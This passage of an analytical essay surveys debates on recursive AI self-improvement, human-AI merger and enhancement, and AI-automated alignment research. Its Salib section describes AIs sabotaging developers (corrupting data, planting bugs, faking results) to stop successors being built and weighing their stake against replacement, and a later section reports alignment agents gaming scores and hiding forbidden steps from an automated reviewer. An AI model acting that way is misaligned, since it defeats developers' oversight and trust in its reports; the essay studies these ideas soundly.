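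Narayanan has also become more guarded about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In earlier remarks quoted by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, he did not expect it to be an exception to the slow spread of technology. In the keynote he defended the "normal technology" view only "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that if the obstacles to fully automated research prove easy to remove, people should expect dramatic gains.

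Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI progress will explode across the board, though they expect it to be rapid where success is easy to verify, as with the speed and efficiency of AI systems. Yet efficiency gains would help AI speed up its own development, because a developer can run twice as many copies of a model that costs half as much. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new bottlenecks tend to appear once old ones have gone. For example, the need to build power supplies for data centres became clear only after companies had started to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the centres.

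The main weakness of the argument from slow adoption is that an AI company can use its own models without waiting for hospitals and law firms to reorganise. Slow adoption may prolong AI's dependence on human workers, but it does little to delay the next generation of AI. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* that it might soon be possible to build a system smart enough to develop its own successor, and that this would transform the economy and the wider world. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, so he sees the research up close and also has a stake in it. Limits on computing hardware and experiments are harder to dismiss, because they also apply to AI companies' own research.

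Another dispute is over how far AI can surpass human performance. Narayanan argues that a surprising number of tasks resemble weather forecasting, where chaos limits what any intelligence can predict and people are already near the limit. *AI as Normal Technology* predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, claims that both predictions are already false or soon will be.

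Narayanan thinks that a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems were aligned, and that keeping people in charge will take policy and politics. Amdahl's law makes that harder, because once AI has sped up everything else, human approval becomes the slowest step, and a company that requires it may lose to one that doesn't.

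### An AI's reasons to leave its successor unbuilt

Good had imagined a machine that refuses to design its successor, and Chalmers listed such reluctance among the things that might prevent an explosion. The law professor Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, built a full argument on the idea. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for the way a goal-seeking system would act, so nothing depends on whether it has feelings. His reasoning runs as follows:

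1. A highly capable system can have almost any goal, and almost any goal gives it reasons to protect itself and gather resources. This makes it dangerous to anyone whose goals conflict with its own.
2. Nobody has a reliable way to align a system more capable than themselves.
3. An AI that builds an improved successor faces the same danger as the people who build AI.
4. An AI that understands this has reason not to improve itself until it can align the result.
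5. Such AIs could probably cooperate to hold back, since there would be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect one another's code.

Salib defends the third step against the objection that an AI could simply give its successor the same goals. He gives the example of an AI that people trained to make paper clips. It was rewarded for making them, but it learned to value bending metal. If it trains a successor with the same rewards, the successor may find that casting metal is more efficient and learn to value that instead. The original would then have failed to pass on its goal, even though the successor makes more paper clips.

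Real systems have made this kind of mistake. In an experiment that Salib cites, researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. To copy its learned goals directly, an AI would first have to find them among billions of parameters. It could make exact copies of itself, but they would compete with it if its goal were to maximise the amount of metal that it bends itself.

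Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities:

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Recognising the danger, then improving itself and aligning the result, in either order | Waits until it can do both |
| Improving itself, recognising the danger, aligning the result | Improves for a while, then pauses |
| Improving itself, aligning the result, recognising the danger | Improves without a pause |
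| Aligning the result, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib thinks AIs will be able to recognise the danger of self-improvement before they can improve themselves, and to improve themselves before they can solve alignment. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, only a few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly the human level, "at least if AIs have their way", which would give people a chance to solve alignment before it resumes. He isn't very worried that AIs might solve alignment before they can improve themselves. That would be likely only if alignment were the easier problem, in which case people, who can already improve AI, should be close to solving alignment too.

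Salib accepts that the argument fails if the AI can align its successor. Even a partial solution to alignment might be enough, because an AI could tolerate some risk for a much better chance of reaching its goals. Human developers who understand the dangers of AI and build it anyway are making a similar bet.

Whether an AI would object to being replaced also depends on its goals. If it wants the world to contain more paper clips, no matter who makes them, it has no reason to object to a better machine with the same goal. But even if it didn't care about its own survival, it would object to a successor that made staples. An AI that cared only about finishing its current task would not object to either successor, and if the task was to train a better model, it would train one. Salib expects most AIs to have goals that refer to themselves, because training usually rewards a system for what it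 does itself. That is plausible for the paper clip machine but much less certain for an AI trained to do whatever its users ask.

The most serious difficulty is that developers can improve an AI regardless of what it wants. Salib acknowledges that people might push AI to superhuman levels without its help. In the AXRP interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), he said he expects companies to switch off misaligned systems or retrain them to have different preferences. Both outcomes are bad for the system's existing goals. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it anyway can't save itself by refusing to work on a successor. It might do better to help with the research and try to pass on some of its own goals.

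To prevent the improvement, AIs would have to work against their developers. Salib suggests that they could corrupt research data, put bugs in code, damage hardware and produce false results that lead researchers into dead ends. If they succeeded, AI progress would slow, but only because people had already lost control of part of their research.

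## The case that people can keep pace by enhancing themselves

Even if AI progress doesn't slow down, people might keep up with the machines by joining themselves to them. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Elon Musk are the best-known supporters of this view. Its supporters favour different methods, but they share an argument:

1. Whatever makes AI smarter, people can connect it to a human mind.
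2. A mind with an AI attached is at least as capable as that AI alone.
3. Each new AI generation therefore makes the connected mind more capable too, so the gap between people and machines need not open.

Step 2 looks safe because the person can always accept the AI's answer, but someone who always does so contributes nothing. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) gives the example of a calculator, which supplies the right answer without making its user better at mathematics. Similarly, a person with an AI could keep pace with the best AI systems while doing less and less of the thinking.

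Whether that counts as keeping pace depends on what people want from it. There are at least three possibilities:

- **Matching ability:** enhanced people can do whatever the best AI can do, about as fast.
- **Checking:** they can tell whether an AI's work is correct and safe, even if they couldn't have produced it.
- **Having a say:** AI systems act on people's decisions, and people understand enough to make those decisions their own.

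Checking an answer can take much less ability than producing it. A computer may need years to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but only a moment to multiply them and check the result. There is no such test for a plan to reorganise an economy. Having a say in a decision may take even less ability than checking. A patient can decide whether to have an operation without being able to judge the surgeon's technique, though she depends on the surgeon to describe the risks honestly.

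### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and people to merge with it around 2045. He told the American radio programme Science Friday that he was "sticking with" the later date. *„Profetul” singularității*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reports that he expects brain-computer interfaces to add artificial components to people's decision-making in the 2030s. Microscopic robots would then enter the brain through its capillaries, and by 2045 intelligence would have grown a millionfold.

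In an older interview with WNYC Studios, a radio producer, Kurzweil said that information technology doubles roughly every year. Twenty years of doubling would give about a millionfold increase. But only the machine part of a merged mind grows at that rate. The brain cells stay as they are, so the millionfold figure describes the brain and machine together.

Kurzweil makes it almost certain that people will match AI's ability by treating AI as part of humanity. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he points out that people created the machines that now use language, and calls this "a way of us expanding who we are". If AI counts as part of humanity, then humanity can't fall behind it by definition, but that leaves open what happens to the people who are not machines. In BBC Science Focus's *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, Kurzweil described 2045 as the point "where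 we no longer have control of AI". On his account, then, people could match AI's ability and still lose control of it. The American magazine The Nation (2026) also quotes his warning that anyone who declines to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

In September 2026 he started to work on the connection itself, as an adviser to Subsense, a Californian company that wants to put magnetically controlled nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. "Ultimately we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said at the announcement (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). The company was still experimenting on mice, and the headset it showed to visitors was a non-working mock-up.

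### Musk and the speed of communication

Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, an early interview about its purpose, he said that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed those primates into very small habitats. He wanted "symbiosis" with AI so that the same would not happen to people, and a "democratization of intelligence" so that nobody could monopolise it.

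Musk's current argument is about bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between people and machines. 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese business news report, summarises a television interview he gave that September. He said that people communicate at a peak of about 100 bits per second and computers at a trillion, so even an AI that wanted to serve people would find talking to them like talking to a tree. He argued that any technology that speeds up human communication would therefore improve alignment between people and machines.

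At those rates, a person would need about 317 years to convey what a computer sends in one second. An implant a thousand times faster than the human peak would cut this to just under four months. *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), from the Chinese portal 凤凰网, reports that Musk concedes present devices are far from the interface he wants. It describes his final goal as turning people into cyborgs who can process information fast enough to compete with AI. That would require people to match AI's ability, and a faster connection alone wouldn't be enough.

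The claim about alignment is easier to defend because it requires only that people have a say. If an implant picked up reactions that people can't put into words, an AI might learn more about what they want. But the difficulty is often in working out what they want, and a faster connection doesn't do that for them. Communicating the decision can take very little information. The man in Ashby's example needed a single bit to tell his secretary which plumber to ring, and she did the rest. Musk's example also involves an AI that is already willing to serve. Better communication would help such an AI avoid misunderstandings, but it wouldn't give an unwilling one a reason to obey.

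### Adding to the brain

Engineers could try to raise a brain's capacity by replacing parts of it or adding to it. In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) prefers adding, because replacement parts have to fit inside the skull. He compares adding a machine, connected by an implant, with adding a brain organoid, a piece of brain tissue grown from stem cells.

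A connected machine can be as powerful as its builders can make it. However, Kitamura assumes that a person's consent is genuine only if the processing that decides it takes place in her own brain. He writes Φ<sub>H</sub> for the capacity of the natural brain and *I*<sub>flow</sub> for the information that passes between brain and machine. The brain has to handle everything that passes, so *I*<sub>flow</sub> can't exceed Φ<sub>H</sub>. How much a person can genuinely decide depends on both quantities:

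genuine deciding = *g*(Φ<sub>H</sub>, *I*<sub>flow</sub>) ≤ *g*(Φ<sub>H</sub>, Φ<sub>H</sub>)

The right-hand side stays fixed however good the machine becomes. If AI's ability grows exponentially, it will pass this ceiling, and Kitamura concludes that implants alone can't keep up. Suppose the ceiling is ten times the capacity of a natural brain and AI's ability doubles every year. Implants would then let people keep up for about 3.3 years after AI reached the human level. Raising the ceiling to a hundred times would only double that period.

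Kitamura proposes adding organoids, which in his model enlarge the part of the mind that makes decisions. He thinks larger organoids are more likely to change who the person is, so he recommends a hybrid in which a machine supplies some of the extra capacity and the organoid can be smaller.

Kitamura assumes engineering advanced enough for organoids to grow without limit, so the model can't show that they would. Tissue that outgrew the skull would also need a connection to the original brain, which would have to handle whatever passed through it. The ceiling would then return, unless the new tissue itself gave consent, and then it isn't clear whose consent that would be. Kitamura acknowledges that he left out how quickly each technology would develop, which a race with AI depends on.

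### Doing the research together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster (2025) of FAIR, an AI laboratory at Meta, object to the goal of AI that improves itself without human involvement. They propose keeping people involved, without surgery, through "co-improvement", in which developers build AI specifically to do research with people. Developers would design tests of how well a system collaborates at each stage of research, from choosing a problem to analysing errors, and train it to do better, much as they already do for coding. The researchers and the AI would then use what they learned to build a better collaborator, following Engelbart's plan for tools that help build better tools.

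Weston and Foerster think AI will eventually "surpass humans in all task metrics, and by a large margin". They still want to preserve people's ability to check and steer the research, and they hope people will always be "a necessary, but maximally augmented" part of decisions.

Weston and Foerster argue that co-improvement would be faster as well as safer than full automation, because people and AI are currently good at different things. They report no experiment comparing the two in their position paper. The argument for speed holds only while AI lacks some of the skills that research requires. Once AI is better at every task, people remain necessary only if a rule requires their involvement. Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Their proposal therefore gives people influence over how that superintelligence is built,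 but they don't explain what would keep people necessary afterwards.

### The slow half of the team

Kitamura's ceiling is one example of a wider problem, which is that the person in any team of a person and a machine becomes the slowest part as the machine improves. By Amdahl's law, if people must do 5 per cent of a job at their old speed, the team can work at most 20 times as fast as people alone.

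This is also an argument for enhancement. If the person is holding up the team, making her think twice as fast raises the limit from 20 times to 40. But cutting her share of the work from 5 per cent to 1 per cent raises the limit to 100 times, without surgery. A company or an army in a race would probably cut her share because that is cheaper.

Weston and Foerster can reply that people supply the direction, and that research in the wrong direction doesn't count as fast progress. That is a good reason to keep people involved as long as they can recognise a wrong direction. They could review only the most important decisions instead of every step. But someone would have to choose those decisions, and if the AI did, people would see only the ones it classed as important.

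### The cyborg horse

In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the whole project of matching AI. They compare enhanced people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. In principle, somebody could build a cyborg horse as fast as the fastest racing car. But it wouldn't be ready before the racing car, or even at about the same time, if work on it had begun twenty years before the first mass-market car.

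The comparison is persuasive because the horse's engineers would need to understand both engines and how to attach them to a living animal, while carmakers need to understand only engines. Connecting AI to a brain likewise requires everything needed to build the AI, plus a great deal of neuroscience. The first step of the shared argument could therefore be true and people could still fail to keep pace. If each AI generation took two years to connect and a new one appeared every six months, enhanced people would always be four generations behind.

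The delay would matter less if each new AI system could connect through an existing implant. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that screens already give people such a connection, and that the visual system absorbs written words very well. To beat reading, an implant would have to deliver knowledge in the form the brain uses for thoughts and beliefs, which scientists are far from decoding. Keyboards and steering wheels are also hard to beat for sending instructions.

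A better reply is that people don't need to outrun a car, because they can drive it. The horse comparison is a strong argument against people matching AI's ability, but a weaker one against their having a say in what AI does. Driving has limits, however. A driver who takes a second to react at 100 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres before she responds. In a car 10,000 times faster, she would travel 278 kilometres in the same second. She could still choose the destination, just as people could still choose an AI's goals if it had none of its own.

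### Would AI speed up enhancement?

AI can help scientists study the brain, whereas car engines gave horse breeders little help. Kurzweil relies on AI's help with research. He told BBC Science Focus that AI is already rapidly speeding up medicine and drug discovery. IBTimes Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* quotes his prediction that AI, nanotechnology and neuroscience will converge.

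AI will probably make enhancement arrive sooner. But to keep a gap from opening between people and AI, it would have to speed up brain science at least as much as it speeds up AI research, and there are good reasons to expect it won't. AI researchers can test a change to a program within hours or weeks, while brain researchers have to test a device on animals and then on volunteers, who need time to heal and learn to use it. If a twenty-year enhancement project included twelve years of waiting for bodies to heal and adapt, it would still take twelve years even if AI made the rest of the work instant. That is enough time for 24 generations of AI, at one every six months.

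Kurzweil told WNYC Studios that scientists would finish reverse-engineering the brain by 2029, the same year he expected human-level AI. In a later Science Friday interview, he said that most people expected human-level AI even sooner. A merger between people and AI would require both advances, but brain science has not kept up with his schedule in the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that progress in decoding the brain might advance AI before it enhances people, because AI researchers could borrow a half-understood idea about how brains store knowledge while biologists were still turning it into a working implant.

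A superintelligent AI might later finish the neuroscience very quickly, but people would have to let it alter their brains when they could no longer check its work. If they had good reason to trust it, they would already have solved alignment without keeping pace. AI could give enhancement an advantage if developers stopped making AI more capable and used existing systems to study the brain. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to enhance themselves because they hope smarter people can find a way out of the danger, but they insist that enhancement is no substitute for halting AI research.

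### Whether the person survives

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a person who chose to merge with AI would survive to benefit from it. In *The Future of the Mind*, she imagines someone who gets a chip to improve her memory, years later gets another to connect her to the internet, and then adds one enhancement after another. Schneider asks of such a series, "At what point will you even be you?"

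Whether a person would survive merging with AI depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Schneider's *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, published in Nautilus and excerpted from her 2019 book *Artificial You*, sets out the main theories. A person is essentially her body and brain according to one theory, and a psychological pattern that could in principle continue in silicon according to another. Kurzweil leans towards the pattern theory and compares himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. Another view is that the self is an illusion, so there is no self to lose.

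Schneider argues against the pattern theory with a story from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. After the scan, he is still in the scanner and still dying. The android has the same pattern, but two people can't both be Jake. Schneider concludes that a matching pattern isn't enough for survival, which may also require an unbroken path through space and time.

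A gradual merger avoids this problem because it never produces a second Jake. Chalmers recommended that route in a 2009 talk, with a machine taking over "neuron by neuron" while the person stays conscious. Schneider's objection then rests on how much the person changes. Nobody thinks people die from the enormous changes of growing up, but Kurzweil wants a millionfold increase in intelligence, and on his own theory a person can survive a change of material more easily than a change of pattern. Kitamura doesn't address this danger for implants. In his model, the risk to identity depends only on the size of the added organoid, so adding any number of chips would carry no risk.

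If someone enhances herself to keep a say over AI, it may matter less whether she remains strictly the same person than whether she still cares about the same things. Before a radical upgrade, she faces much the same problem as Salib's AI, which hesitates to build a more capable successor because it can't be sure the successor would share its goals. She could upgrade in small steps and stop after each one to ask whether she still approved of the result, but the last upgrade would already have changed the person making that judgment.

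## The case that enhanced people could make AI safe without keeping pace

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people enhanced to be somewhat more able than today's best scientists could work out how to build a safe superintelligence, as long as nobody builds an unsafe one first. They don't expect enhanced people to keep pace with AI.

### Halt first, then enhance

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue roughly as follows:

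1. Aligning a superintelligence is possible in principle.
2. Today's researchers are nowhere near doing it, and they can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right.
3. An AI clever enough to solve the problem for them would already be dangerous, and they couldn't check its answer.
4. Enhanced people might be clever enough to find a solution and recognise it, and they would start out with human motives.
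5. They would need years or decades, so the development of frontier AI has to stop first.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer no proof of the first step and say only that the problem doesn't look unsolvable to them. If a safe superintelligence is impossible, enhanced researchers might at least discover this, but the halt would then have to be permanent.

Yudkowsky and Soares use alchemy as their example for the second step. A physicist can make gold from lead by knocking particles out of the lead nucleus. Knowing how to do this should feel different from only believing that one knows, but the alchemists kept fooling themselves. Most sciences survive such mistakes because experiments eventually expose them. Yudkowsky and Soares think a mistake in aligning a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

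Today's researchers do have trouble recognising misalignment, even in systems they can test. Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release audits did not detect severe misalignment in its models. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who supports enhancement for much the same reasons as Yudkowsky and Soares, spent seven years on the problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. According to Mother Jones (2026), he concluded that he wasn't smart enough to solve it, and he doesn't think anyone else alive is either.

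Greater intelligence is much less certain to fix this. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Einstein, who arrived at general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. They hope that people beyond his level would notice when they were rationalising, and would expect an idea to work only when it was going to. But Einstein published an incorrect version of the theory in 1913 and defended it for two years, and he spent his last three decades on a unified theory that never succeeded. Newton, who was at least as gifted, practised alchemy. Evidently, people of great ability can have deep insights without the self-knowledge that the plan requires. People more able than either man might do better, but there are no known examples.

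The halt has to come first because enhanced researchers would lose a race. Yudkowsky and Soares write that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving an AI breakthrough in 2028 or 2032. Even if medicine produced such people quickly, they would have a harder task than their competitors, who could build powerful AI without making it safe. How long the halt lasted would depend largely on the method of enhancement, since genetically enhanced children would need time to grow up. Yudkowsky and Soares would also welcome a halt supported by people who want enhancement banned, and leave the argument about enhancement for later.

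Benson-Tilsen is less insistent on the order, because he thinks people probably have some decades left anyway. But he also explains why a halt needs something like enhancement. He says that delaying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as generally capable as a person, "only helps if you have an out". A halt protects people only while it holds, so they have to use that time to find a safe way to end it. Enhancement is one candidate, and Yudkowsky and Soares recommend pursuing several.

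### How much enhancement the plan needs

Yudkowsky and Soares ask for people "one or two steps beyond" researchers such as Einstein and the mathematician John von Neumann, without saying how large a step is. Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, wants many people at +7 SD, which corresponds to an IQ of 205. On the normal curve, about one person in 780 billion would reach that level, and roughly 117 billion people have ever lived.

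He chose this target because he believes handling AGI well will require solving philosophical problems that people today can't solve in time. He doesn't ask for more than seven SDs because changing the process that creates people carries many risks, and going further would add unnecessary ones.

The two targets are closer than they look, because a normal curve puts the ablest of eight billion people at about +6.3 SD, less than one SD below +7. The greater change would be in how many people reach that level. One such person could still be wrong, could follow only one line of thought at a time and might choose to work on something else, whereas a thousand could divide up the problem and check one another's work for mistakes.

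Yudkowsky and Soares most want people who know when they are wrong, and a very high IQ might not provide that. Benson-Tilsen's list of desirable qualities includes wisdom, taste and judgement, and he calls IQ a very imperfect but workable measure of problem-solving ability. IQ tests don't measure whether people notice when they are fooling themselves, so choosing genes for high scores would improve that ability only to the extent that it correlates with IQ.

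Yudkowsky and Soares think enhancement deserves far more investment than it gets. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund opened a grant round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", with $2 million to $4 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Applications closed on 8 July, and the fund expects to announce its recommendations by the end of November. In its call for applications, the fund presents enhancement as a way for people "to keep pace with AI", a more ambitious aim than solving alignment during a halt. The research it funds could serve either purpose.

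### Benson-Tilsen's further reasons

Cleverer people might also reduce the danger in ways other than solving alignment. Benson-Tilsen collected some of these in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). "HIA" stands for human intelligence amplification and "X-risk" for existential risk, here the risk that AGI destroys humanity. He admits that he favours enhancement partly because Yudkowsky does, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

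His shortest argument uses a test from moral philosophy. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspected that many people oppose raising human intelligence just because they prefer things as they are. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Most customers in each group wanted to keep the service they had, about 60 per cent of those with the more reliable service and 58 per cent of those with the less reliable one. Fewer than 6 per cent of the first group would accept the worse service at a lower price, and a similarly small share of the second group preferred the more reliable service.

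To detect such a bias, Bostrom and Ord ask opponents of enhancement whether it would be good to *lower* everyone's intelligence by some safe method. Most would say no. They then have to believe that human intelligence happens to be at or near the best possible level. They need to explain why, though they may have a good explanation.

Benson-Tilsen applies the test to existential risk. He argues that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, and that the present level is unlikely to be the safest one, so raising it would probably help. His argument doesn't assume that unaligned AI would kill everyone. But his question is narrower than Bostrom and Ord's, which makes the test easier for opponents of enhancement to pass. Few people would say that a less intelligent humanity would be better off overall, but someone who thinks that clever people are building dangerous AI could consistently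 say that it would be safer from AI, because it would take longer to build any.

Another of his reasons is that abundance would weaken the motive to build AGI. People want it for cures, longer lives, cheap energy and new science. If millions of geniuses were already supplying these, there would be less reason to risk building AGI, and the public would have less sympathy for companies that did. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI research. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the book's website, adds that cleverer people would be better at designing treaties and professional rules.

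This argument only requires AGI to be dangerous enough to be worth delaying, not certain to kill us. But abundance doesn't reduce rivalry, and cures for cancer wouldn't have reassured the West Point cadets who spoke to Chalmers. The enhanced people would also have to grow up before they could make anyone richer, so their inventions could help prolong a halt but not start one. Benson-Tilsen cites the long trend towards better health, less war and more generous welfare as evidence that wealth makes societies behave better, but nuclear weapons and the AI industry also emerged during those centuries of growing wealth.

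Benson-Tilsen also argues that intelligence helps people do good more than it helps them do harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Extra intelligence helps most when people get only one attempt, because they have to understand the problem in advance. People trying to make AGI safe are in that position if the first mistake kills everyone, while people who simply want to build a powerful AGI can learn from a failure and try again.

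This reason depends heavily on the assumption that unaligned AI kills everyone. If early failures were serious but survivable, researchers could learn from them as engineers learn from plane crashes, and patience and good reporting might matter more than genius. There could still be a point beyond which a failure would be irreversible, and foresight would help researchers judge where it lay. But they would need less foresight if systems just short of that point resembled the ones beyond it.

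Benson-Tilsen's suggestion that even the leaders of AI companies would be less dangerous if they were smarter depends on the same assumption. He expects that they would see more vividly that they were building something lethal, and he thinks a large number of obviously brilliant critics would make it hard for the rest to continue. If AI isn't that lethal, there is no reason to expect brilliant people to conclude that it is. He concedes that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but thinks this becomes harder as the danger becomes more concrete.

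### Whether enhanced people would share ordinary values

Yudkowsky and Soares call people "pre-aligned". An enhanced researcher would have the same kind of brain and the same basic emotions as everyone else, whereas even an AI that sounds human may work very differently inside. People also have some practice at telling kind people from ruthless ones.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge rejects this reasoning. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a post that defends enhancement, quotes his claim that amplifying human intelligence creates a "deeper and more intractable alignment problem" than AI does. He thinks people avoid that conclusion only by assuming that humans and their transhuman descendants have some inexplicable access to human values.

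Millidge writes about a "biosingularity", meaning biological enhancement far beyond the present human range. Yudkowsky and Soares want a small increase and then a stop, so both views could be right. Benson-Tilsen would stop at +7 SD, for a reason that also allows for the danger Millidge describes. He is especially wary of brain emulation for similar reasons. Scientists would copy what they could of a brain and fill the gaps with whatever worked, and the structures most closely tied to values may be among the hardest to model. Enhancement that uses genetic variants already common in the population looks safer, although nobody has seen so many of them combined in one person.

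However, the plan needs people who are unusually careful and unusually concerned for others, because ordinary human values aren't enough. Von Neumann, one of the two scientists Yudkowsky and Soares use as a benchmark, had values well within the human range, yet he favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the people chosen should be "visibly altruistic and charitable" before their intelligence is raised, and that it should rise slowly.

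That would be sensible for adults. But Benson-Tilsen thinks the method that will work is altering the genome before birth, and nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow up to be charitable. A project could raise many enhanced children and later recruit the kindest, but the others would be just as clever and free to do as they liked. Even the kind ones would not have agreed to any of this, and they might not want to spend their lives on a problem their parents' generation had left them.

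### Whether a small group could seize power

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that people may reasonably fear a power grab by the group that builds the first superintelligence. They propose a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives, but don't explain what it would look like. If its members were much cleverer than its inspectors, they might find loopholes that the inspectors had overlooked, or persuade the inspectors that a dangerous step was necessary. Ordinary people would then have to trust the enhanced group's account of its own work, much as they would have to trust an AI's.

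Enhanced people would have less of an advantage over everyone else than a superintelligence would. They need sleep and food, and can't copy themselves. They would probably also disagree among themselves, so an outsider could ask one to examine another's claims. The greatest danger would come if they succeeded, because a group able to build an aligned superintelligence would have to decide whose instructions it followed.

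Benson-Tilsen relies on wide access to limit this danger. In his view, societies stay decent largely because a moral majority restrains the minority who would do harm. He thinks a technology strengthens that majority if everyone can use it but weakens it if only a few can. His argument is explicitly conditional on enhancement becoming widely available.

Wide access is hard to combine with a carefully chosen team. If thousands of families use the technology, no single institution selects or supervises the enhanced people, and some may well go into AI companies. But if only one institution uses it, the majority gets no stronger. A programme could begin with wide access and later form its team from volunteers. This would spread the power more evenly, but it would also make the halt harder to enforce because more people could break it.

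### Letting AI do the alignment research

Many AI researchers also doubt that people can solve alignment in time, and hope that AI systems will do it for them. Yudkowsky and Soares object that such systems would be dangerous, and that people have no known correct answers to train them with.

This rival plan has moved faster than enhancement. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an AI agent that, with little human help, reduced several faults in language models, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In April, Anthropic published work on training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, which stands in for people supervising an AI cleverer than themselves. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reported that nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude recovered 97 per cent of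 the performance that the strong model loses by having a weak teacher, whereas human researchers had recovered 23 per cent. Measuring this loss requires knowing the right answers, which people supervising a real superintelligence would often lack.

The broadest test came in August, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten faults, among them deception, sycophancy and obeying harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small language model and tried them out for up to 48 hours. On each test, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the new training covered:

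share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60 to 90 out of 100 would have closed three-quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results of the tests for each fault with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one test scored zero overall. They also threw out methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

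The agents improved the models on all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They covered seven of the faults, and on every one the best AI method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the people closed 20 per cent.

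Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest favored the agents, which could test and revise their ideas, while the researchers had to submit theirs untested. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, and being able to try 150 ideas cheaply is an advantage, even if it isn't greater insight. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results.

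Chen and colleagues picked these faults partly because public tests for them already existed. They say success is much harder to measure on problems such as finding information that a model has but leaves out of its answers. The results therefore refute the view that AI must be dangerously superhuman before it can do useful alignment research, but not the objection from Yudkowsky and Soares, which concerns problems where people don't know how to judge the answers.

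Chen and colleagues also detected cheating by agents in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. That reviewer was itself a copy of Claude, and the cases it caught are weak evidence of how many it missed.

Honest agents could mislead people too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines a plan in which AI agents build the evidence that each new generation of agents is safe, and gradually take over the research. It argues that the evidence could be catastrophically wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Human researchers also make unnoticed errors on tasks that are hard to supervise, but copies of one model tend to make the same errors as each other. If three reviewers each miss a certain flaw one time in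 five, all three will miss it one time in 125 if their errors are independent, but may miss it one time in five if they are copies with the same blind spot.

Enhanced people would have more varied blind spots than copies of a model, though a shared teacher or fashionable theory might give them some of the same ones. Their main advantage over AI agents would be in deciding what to measure and noticing when a good score is meaningless. Chen and colleagues still have people choose the tests, but nobody has yet shown that a higher IQ makes people better at choosing them.

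## The case that human enhancement would raise the risk from AI

Cleverer people might solve alignment sooner, but also build dangerous AI sooner. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), by Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement and favours it, gives the fullest list of ways it could backfire. He looked for any argument that might persuade him to stop. He says he doesn't believe many of the arguments as he states them, but that some give him "real pause". Two months later, in *New cause area*, he wrote that he thinks enhancement would reduce the danger from AI, but isn't sure.

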